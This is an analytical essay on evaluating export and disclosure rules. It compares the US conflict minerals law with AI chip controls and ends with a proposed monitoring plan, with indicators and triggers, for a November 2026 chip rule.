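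Chinese companies still wanted the H200. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was the obstacle, as it reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 of the chips, for training models, and wanted companies to run models on Chinese chips.

Jordamøn blames Washington for this, arguing that each reversal taught Chinese planners that the United States could cut them off again. That is plausible, but Beijing wanted to depend less on American technology long before the chip controls. Tang and Tran suggest that the licence conditions may have deterred Beijing, because close American monitoring of Chinese data centres looks like a spying risk. Beijing may also have withheld approvals to gain leverage in negotiations.

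The relaxation has so far done little to keep China on American hardware, as some officials wanted, or to speed up Chinese AI, as others feared. The earlier estimate of China's supply for 2026, which was deliberately generous, included 1.4 million H200s. Using about 100,000 instead would reduce the total from 3.2 million H100-equivalents to about 1.9 million. But part of that shortage is now Beijing's choice, so the American controls don't account for all of it.

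### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS said that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". This was a prediction, since the import caps had not been in place long enough to have any effect. In terms of the decision rule, officials withdrew the Diffusion Rule because they thought it would probably backfire, which meant they could not observe whether it would.

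Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the Commerce Department's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

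The delay created doubt about a restriction that BIS wanted to keep. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS could have avoided a year of uncertainty by publishing, in May 2025, a list of the provisions that remained in force.

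Morrison Foerster report that BIS finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The same document imposed the new licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. By then, companies there had bought chips and borrowed money believing they could serve Chinese customers, so tightening the rules cost them more than it would have in 2025.

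### Changing the conflict minerals law

The President can end the disclosure requirement in the US conflict minerals law only by certifying that armed groups no longer benefit from the mineral trade. The law has no provision for what should happen if violence increases.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relaxed its enforcement in April 2017, for a different reason. A court had ruled that the government could not force companies to declare that their products were not conflict-free. SEC staff then said they would not recommend action against companies that filed a basic disclosure without the detailed account of how they had checked their suppliers. This reduced costs for American companies but did not help miners who had lost their buyers. Congress left the statute in place, and companies were still filing disclosures in 2024.

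The change is also a poor test of what repeal would do, because an increase in recorded violence after April 2017 could instead reflect that year's surge in fighting or the Kivu Security Tracker's better records.

The European Union had more time to learn from the boycott, because it adopted its own regulation seven years after the American law. Koch and Burlyuk (2019), in *Conflict minerals policy shows the EU can and does learn*, identify three changes:

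- **Worldwide scope.** A company could avoid the American paperwork by leaving the region. Under the EU regulation, it would face similar checks for high-risk areas elsewhere.
- **Gradual introduction.** The EU adopted the regulation in 2017 and applied it from 2021, so that buyers would have time to build tracing systems.
- **Credit for improvement.** Companies have to show what they have done to make the situation better, instead of declaring themselves conflict-free.

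These changes would help to prevent another sudden boycott, but they don't make gold any harder to carry in a briefcase.

Koch and Burlyuk also describe how politics shaped the lessons the EU drew from the American law. Campaigners for regulation cited the American experience to argue for worldwide scope, which they got, while opponents cited it to argue for a voluntary scheme, which they got in part. Lessons that fitted a memorable phrase such as "blood minerals" had more influence than complaints about paperwork. Simple stories had helped to produce the faulty American law, and they also affected which of its faults the EU corrected.

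Koch and Burlyuk wrote before the regulation applied, so they show that the EU changed the design but not that the new design works better. Even if the regulation had caused little disruption when it began to apply in 2021, that would have been weak evidence for the new design, because the buyers most likely to leave Congo had done so ten years earlier. A better test would compare mines in high-risk areas that the American law never covered, where the EU rule was the first to affect buyers.

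### Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and triggers

Lawmakers can decide in advance when they will reconsider a rule. The options differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| | If officials do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause: an expiry date written into the rule | The rule ends | A working rule can lapse, or legislators can renew a bad one out of habit |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues | Nobody has to act on the findings |
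| Pre-set trigger: a level of an indicator at which a review must start | The rule continues until the indicator reaches that level | The indicator may be wrong or easy to manipulate |

The conflict minerals law shows the weakness of scheduled reviews. Congress ordered the Government Accountability Office to repeatedly assess the SEC's rule but did not commit to responding. The SEC could have proposed changes, but it disputed the findings.

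An expiry date forces a decision, but not necessarily one based on evidence. One example is the rule that extended BIS's restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries, although in this case it is the suspension that expires, which brings the rule back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027. At the same time, China extended its suspension of controls on 16 American organisations for two months and attributed the decision to trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates suggest that both governments timed their extensions to the negotiations rather than to a study of the subsidiary rule's effects.

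Other changes to the chip controls also followed events. The H200 decision came after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The October 2023 revision is the clearest case of BIS responding to evidence about how its rule was working, as it came after Nvidia had openly designed chips to fit the limits.

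The EU's cap on Russian oil is closer to a working trigger. Since 2025, the EU has regularly reset the cap by formula to 15% below the average market price of Russian crude, which lowered it to $44.10 a barrel in February 2026. The formula keeps the cap up to date, but it doesn't measure whether the cap is still reducing Russia's income.

A trigger for backfire has to take false alarms into account. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the November rule will increase China's total computing power. They choose a warning sign, such as a fall in grey-market prices while Malaysian data centres are selling their chips. They expect to see it 60% of the time if the rule is backfiring and 15% of the time if it isn't. If the sign appears, the chance of backfire becomes:

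(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%

With the costs used earlier, a 50% chance justifies withdrawing the rule if doing so would prevent all future harm, but not if it would prevent only half. If the sign also appeared 30% of the time when the rule was working, the chance would rise only to 33%, and officials should keep the rule while they look for better evidence. Doing this calculation before the rule takes effect makes it harder to reinterpret the sign afterwards.

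Officials should avoid indicators that an interested party can easily manipulate. Chinese companies' share of China's chip market would be a poor trigger for relaxing the controls, because Beijing can raise it by refusing import permits, as it did for the H200. The total computing power available to Chinese companies is much harder to manipulate, but BIS would need better estimates of smuggling before it could set a trigger level.

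## What researchers can do after a rule is adopted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot tie a trigger to China's total computing power until someone measures smuggling better, and so far researchers outside government have done most of that work. When they measure matters as much as how. In Congo, people argued for years about figures that researchers could have collected before the law passed.

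### Recording predictions and a baseline

In October 2014 the Enough Project, which had campaigned for the conflict minerals law, said that two-thirds of the 3T mines surveyed in three provinces were free of armed groups. It described this as a large improvement, quoting UN experts who had written in 2010 that a military group controlled "almost every mining deposit" in the Kivus. Suluhu's *Enough Project reply to the open letter on ‘conflict minerals’* (2014) contains the full statement.

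But the surveyors who mapped the region before the law found armed groups or soldiers at only about half of the mines. From that starting point, the share of mines without armed groups rose from about 50% to 67%, not from nearly zero. Even this comparison is rough, because the earlier survey included gold mines. Suluhu's rebuttal, *Argumentative techniques in the ‘conflict minerals’ debate* (2014), added that nobody had credible data on whether armed groups had ever controlled all the mines, and that the Kivus alone had far more than 1,000 mines.

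Researchers also need to record their predictions early, in enough detail to check them later. Before the disclosure rule took effect, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that it would cost $71.2 million, while researchers at Tulane University estimated $7.93 billion. In 2026, two members of Congress who oppose the rule put companies' spending at $709 million and six million staff hours, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). The dollar figure is about ten times the SEC's estimate and an eleventh of Tulane's. We can't tell which estimate was closer without knowing which years and companies the later figure covers.

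A prediction that a rule will backfire is even harder to check, because it compares what happens under the rule with what would have happened without it. Researchers can publish separate estimates of how much smuggling they expect with the rule and how much they would have expected without it. They can check only the first against what happens, but publishing the second makes it harder to choose a convenient counterfactual later.

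Forecasts with probabilities are easy to score. The usual method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose one researcher gives a 20% chance that smugglers will bring more than 500,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2027, and another gives 60%. If that happens, the first researcher scores 0.64 and the second 0.16; if it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.36. We can learn little about a researcher's judgement from one forecast, but a lot from a few dozen.

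### Measuring what the rule leaves out

Rules produce plenty of data about whatever they cover. From a sample of 100 company filings, GAO estimated that 63% of companies had reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from in 2023. Of those that then investigated further, 62% still could not determine the source. These figures describe compliance, but they include almost no information about gold smuggled out of Congo.

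Critics of the law had already identified other activities to track. *An Open Letter* (2014), signed that September by 70 academics, activists, politicians and business representatives, reported that some armed groups had moved into charcoal, marijuana, palm oil and soap. Others had left the mines but taxed minerals at roadblocks farther along the route, which could bring in millions of dollars a year. Some sent relatives or civilian allies to run their business at the mine. A surveyor who counted only armed men at mines would miss these activities and record progress.

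For chips, the equivalents include graphics cards weak enough to export freely, computing power that companies declare is for recommender systems, and data centres in countries that BIS has not singled out. Researchers should start counting these before anyone reports a problem, because the starting level will be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Sharing data and code

The Congo studies are unusually easy to compare because the researchers helped each other. Rockmore and colleagues thank Dominic Parker, who co-wrote the first study, for sharing his programs and data, and Jeffrey Bloem and Nik Stoop, who had published their own estimates, for discussing the methods. Starting from Parker's model, Rockmore's team could change the end date or the map of mines and see what difference each change made. If they had started from scratch, it would have been hard to tell whether a different result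 came from a change in Congo or a change in method.

The drawback of sharing code is that anyone who reuses it also adopts its author's assumptions. Most of the studies define the affected territories in much the same way and use the same record of violence. A mistake in either would affect all of those studies, so at least one team should build its own version.

The 8% figure for conflicts over natural resources shows how an unverified number can gain authority when the data behind it aren't shared. The open letter attributed it to internal UN assessments. The Enough Project objected that no such report was public, so nobody could examine its methods. According to the rebuttal on Suluhu, the UN document was confidential, but the letter's signatories had received it. Four years later, Stoop and colleagues wrote in Good Authority that "scholars estimate" the same 8%. This wording omitted the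 UN source, and no outsider had been able to check the number.

Enough had a similar complaint about iTSCi, the tin industry's tracing scheme. iTSCi gathered data on the whole route from mine to exporter but kept legal ownership of the digital records, so independent researchers could not use the most detailed evidence on whether tracing worked. For chips, the closest equivalents are the private shipment data that SemiAnalysis sells and the records that cloud companies keep on their customers.

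### Listening to the people who bear the costs

Although its critics sometimes treated it as an attack on the law, the open letter did not ask for repeal. It said that efforts to make the mineral trade more transparent should continue, and asked for five changes:

- Consult Congo's government and mining communities, few of whom had been asked before the law passed.
- Inspect both mines and smelters regularly, with less delay between inspection and certification.
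- Allow longer transition periods and lower standards where no tracing system existed yet.
- Give Congolese producers enough bargaining power to raise prices and pay minimum wages.
- Address disputes over land, identity and political power, and support mining communities as the 2009 bill would have done.

Two replies came from supporters of the law, the first from a group of 28 civil society organisations from the Kivus and the second from Enough. In its letter of 30 October, Enough called the recommendations thoughtful and helpful. It still defended the law as the main reason companies had changed, but it conceded that "four years went by with almost no support for Congolese miners" and blamed governments, donors and companies for this. It did not discuss whether campaigners should have accepted a law without the $20 million of help in the original bill.

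Congolese people signed both letters. Enough Project's *Open Letter Urges Action to Bolster Dodd-Frank ‘Conflict Minerals’ Law* (2014) quotes Janvier Murairi, who ran a development group in Goma, as saying that armed groups "no longer have a free pass" to sell plundered minerals. The critics' signatories included the president of South Kivu's mining cooperatives. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Aronson (2013), a journalist, in congressional testimony that the law's advocates had disregarded a "consensus opinion of Congolese experts". The experts may have agreed more before the law than after it, but according to the critics' letter, the few people whom campaigners had consulted all supported the law.

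Signatures mostly show who is organised. The Enough Project's *Open Letter on Conflict Minerals* (2014) lists Toby Whitney, who had led the drafting of the law, among its 31 signatories, while the critics included a vice-president of Congo's chamber of mines. Both had a stake in the answer. Surveying a random sample of miners, former miners and their families would give better evidence. Even Rockmore and colleagues did their Congolese interviews in Kinshasa, roughly 1,500 kilometres from the Kivus, with officials, research institutes and aid groups.

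Little of what the open letter asked for happened. The EU phased in its own regulation, but in Washington the critics' findings became useful to people with other aims. When President Trump threatened to suspend the law in 2017, some scholars called him "right on Congo's minerals, but for all the wrong reasons". In June 2026 the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked him to end, revise or waive the disclosure requirements. They mentioned humanitarian harm, but their main argument was competition with China for minerals. Researchers can't control who cites them, but they can state plainly which changes their evidence supports, as the letter did, so that readers can see when someone cites that evidence for something else.

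### Answering official consultations

After Trump's 2017 threat, the State Department asked for comments on responsible mineral sourcing. Global Witness and Amnesty International refused to submit any because the department was vague about its purpose and invited private comments. They believed it wanted material for a weaker replacement. Their refusal made the consultation less legitimate, but it also meant that a larger share of the comments came from companies that wanted the law gone.

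A careful comment can also have no effect. BIS was due to accept comments on the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), but on 13 May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Anyone who had spent four months preparing evidence could still publish it, so researchers should write comments that are useful even if the agency ignores them.

The November 2026 chip rule took effect before anyone could comment, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to focus their comments on the limit for Chinese customers and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Companies will mostly describe costs, so researchers could add information that companies are less likely to offer, such as how many existing contracts fall on each side of the limit.

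Getting those contracts may be difficult. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. In the new rule, BIS nevertheless makes disputed claims about whether some earlier deals were legal. A data-centre operator has little reason to show old contracts to a researcher if the government might use them in a prosecution. Researchers could reduce this problem by collecting only sizes and dates, through a trade association or an auditor who removes the names.

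### An evaluator that officials have to answer

In the conflict minerals law, Congress ordered GAO to assess whether the SEC's rule promoted peace and security. This gave GAO two advantages over university researchers. It could question American officials as part of its job, and it could publish its conclusions along with the SEC's objections and its own replies, an exchange that improved the report.

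The mandate was still a limited success. GAO published its statistical estimates in October 2024, 14 years after the law passed. The mandate covered the SEC's rule, which led to a long argument over whether a boycott that began before the rule should count. No official had to change anything in response to the estimates.

A mandate for the chip controls could avoid these faults. Congress could add one to the remote access bill. The mandate should name the outcome, such as the total computing power available to Chinese companies, and cover effects that begin before a rule is final. It should also set a date for the first estimate and require BIS to reply within a fixed time. GAO would need access to licence data and perhaps classified intelligence, so it might have to publish less than it did on Congo.

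### Correcting earlier claims in public

The article by Stoop and colleagues in Good Authority opens by correcting an earlier version, which wrongly said that Section 1502 had already been suspended. The error was small, but anyone who reads the article will see the correction. By contrast, the UN revised its estimates of child mortality in Iraq with little publicity, and people kept quoting death tolls based on the old estimates.

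Correcting a finding is harder once it has become law. Lawrence Sherman, who led the Minneapolis experiment on arrests for domestic violence, helped run one of the later trials that complicated its result, then argued for repealing mandatory arrest laws. By then many states had adopted them, and repealing a law takes much longer than announcing a new finding. Still, legislators could hardly dismiss him as someone who had always opposed the policy.

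### Who evaluates the AI rules

Few people understand chip controls or compute thresholds well enough to evaluate them, and most of these people have some connection to the rules. The table lists several of them whose work matters most to the evidence so far.

| Evaluator | Connection to the rules | Money or other interests |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Its research and former staff helped shape the chip controls | Began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI risk |
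| McGuire | Worked at the National Security Council while officials were expanding the controls | Has a record in government to defend |
| Epoch AI | Received comments on its Huawei analysis from Saif Khan, who helped design the controls | Has also had major support from Open Philanthropy |
| SemiAnalysis | Outside analyst | Sells data on chip supply |
| Nvidia | Must obey the controls | Would profit from looser ones |
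| Erben and colleagues | Studied thresholds for the European Commission | The Commission enforces the EU threshold |
| Casper, Bailey and Schreier | Proposed stricter counting of compute | The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, employs one of them and funds the other two |
| Frontier Model Forum | Proposed leaving some compute out of the count | Its members are the companies that would have to comply |

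None of these connections shows that a finding is wrong. But a shared funder can make several organisations look like independent sources when the same foundation chose which questions to support, and this is harder to notice than an obvious commercial interest. Results that go against the evaluator's side are more informative. For example, Epoch's high estimate of Huawei's production contradicts the main scenario of McGuire, who supports the controls.

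Disclosure also has to come early. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark Epoch built. Some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems had not known that OpenAI was funding it.

Several evaluators have made forecasts that others will be able to check, including Epoch's estimates of Huawei's output in 2028 and of the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Public reversals are harder to find. The closest case is Khan, who advised continuing to sell China chips for commercial use and later worked on rules that went against that advice. The scaling research gave him a good reason to change his mind, but evaluators need to know exactly which evidence prompted such a change so they can check whether that evidence still holds.

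### Adviser or advocate

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A "pure scientist" publishes findings and stays out of policy. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions from officials. An "issue advocate" argues for a particular policy, while an "honest broker" sets out a range of policies and what each would probably do. Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which experts claim that the science requires the policy they prefer.

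On this view, an honest broker on chip controls would explain how tightening, keeping or relaxing them would affect each of the policy's aims. Someone who wants to slow Chinese AI and someone who wants China to depend on American hardware could then accept the same estimates of those effects and still choose different options.

This role is difficult because someone has to decide which options and harms to include, and leaving out Malaysian companies already favors one side. A researcher who has found strong evidence of harm may also feel obliged to say so plainly. The Congo scholars' letter was advocacy, and it would have been strange for them to list repeal, reform and inaction as if they had no opinion. The letter was weaker because it relied on a number that readers could not check.

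### How much evidence to demand

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can become a way to avoid regulating it. They compare this demand to the tobacco industry's long campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so they could benefit from a high standard of evidence while controlling whether anyone can meet it. The paper recommends 15 regulatory goals for producing evidence, such as having developers register models, report incidents and allow outside assessments.

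The opposing worry is that rules adopted on thin evidence are hard to remove. The conflict minerals law supports this worry, since its disclosure requirement stayed in force after several studies found more violence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) want scientific understanding to guide AI rules, but they too favour policies that add to that understanding, including legal protection for outsiders who test models. So the two papers agree on much of what governments should do now. They differ more on what to do about a danger that researchers can describe but have not yet measured.

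Requiring strong evidence for any change also favours whatever is already in place. GAO estimated that the monthly chance of violence in treated territories with no mines rose by 6 percentage points, with a range of about −1 to +13. Because the range includes zero, this counts as no significant increase. But if this is a 95% range and a reader starts with no view either way, there is about a 95% chance that violence rose. An official who required a significant result before repealing the rule would keep it, even though the same standard would have prevented its adoption.

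Officials could ask for more evidence for rules whose mistakes are permanent than for rules that are easy to reverse, such as a duty to report compute. They should hold claims that a rule works to the same standard as claims that it has backfired.

### Whether publishing a gap helps evaders

A researcher who finds a way around a rule may teach it to people who want to evade the rule. Suppose a gap lets 10 units of computing power through each month and officials would take a year to find and close it. Publication raises the flow to 14 units but leads officials to act sooner:

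unpublished, closed after 12 months: 10 × 12 = 120

published, closed after 6 months: 14 × 6 = 84

published, closed after 12 months: 14 × 12 = 168

Publishing helps in this example only if officials close the gap within about eight and a half months. Researchers would have to judge whether the agency will act that quickly. BIS took about a year to respond to Nvidia's A800.

The effect of publishing a finding also depends on who already knows it. Nvidia could see from the limit in the published rule that a chip with slower connections would be legal, so describing that kind of gap mostly informs legislators and the public. But if a researcher published a list of the front companies they had identified, smugglers would learn which ones to abandon.

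Researchers who find a software security flaw often tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. A researcher who finds a gap in a rule could make a similar compromise, giving BIS the operational details first and publishing the size of the gap later. Without a deadline, an agency could keep an embarrassing gap secret indefinitely.

### A monitoring plan for the November 2026 chip rule

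**Question.** Do Chinese companies have less computing power than they would have had without the rule, and what does the rule cost other customers?

**Dates.**

- **19 December 2026:** Finish collecting baseline data. A 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way also ends around now.
- **10 January 2027:** The suspension of the separate rule on listed companies' subsidiaries is due to end. Record what happens, because it could affect the same buyers.
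- **19 January 2027:** Submit comments to BIS with the baseline, the forecasts and this plan. Ask BIS to publish totals from licence applications and exporters' reports.
- **17 February 2027:** Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit need a licence by now.
- **17 May 2027:** Hold the first review.
- **19 November 2027:** Publish the first full estimate, with data and code.

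**Indicators.** The trigger levels are illustrative, and researchers should adjust them before the licence deadline, not after.

| Indicator | Baseline | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China | About 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025; estimate 2026 by the same method | Extra smuggling offsets half of the fall in renting | Review the rule |
| Grey-market price of banned chips | 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price | Below 1.3 times for two months | Check for new supplies |
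| Chips that South-East Asian data centres sell | Stock on 19 November, from operators | No identifiable buyer for 10% of sales | Inspect sellers and brokers |
| Chinese customers' contracts just below the limit | Contracts from before 19 November, by size | Share doubles | Check for linked sites |
| Undelivered orders from customers without Chinese clients | Orders and delivery times in the previous year | A quarter are more than 90 days late | Issue guidance and speed up licences |
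| Huawei's production | About 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | 25% above the forecast for 2027 | Study substitution separately |

**Calculating the offset.** Suppose forecasters expected Chinese companies to rent 500,000 H100-equivalents and smuggle 300,000 without the rule. A year later, researchers estimate that they rent 200,000 and smuggle 480,000:

(480,000 − 300,000) / (500,000 − 200,000) = 60%

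This passes the trigger for a review, even though the total has fallen from 800,000 to 680,000. Above 100%, the rule would have backfired.

But if the smuggling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the true number could be anywhere from 240,000 to 960,000, and the offset anywhere from −20% to 220%. Using the same method every year removes some of this error, but not enough for officials to suspend the rule based on the volume estimate alone.

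**Handling false alarms.** If each of the six indicators has a 10% chance of passing its trigger by accident, and the accidents are unrelated, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The chance of two or more triggers being met is only 11%. One trigger should therefore lead to the response in the table, and two or more to a formal review of the whole rule. The exception is the smuggling trigger, which starts a review by itself because it comes closest to measuring backfire.

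Someone who neither designed the rule nor sells chips should lead the reviews. The review plan should name that person and every funder, and should go into a public archive with a date stamp before 17 February.
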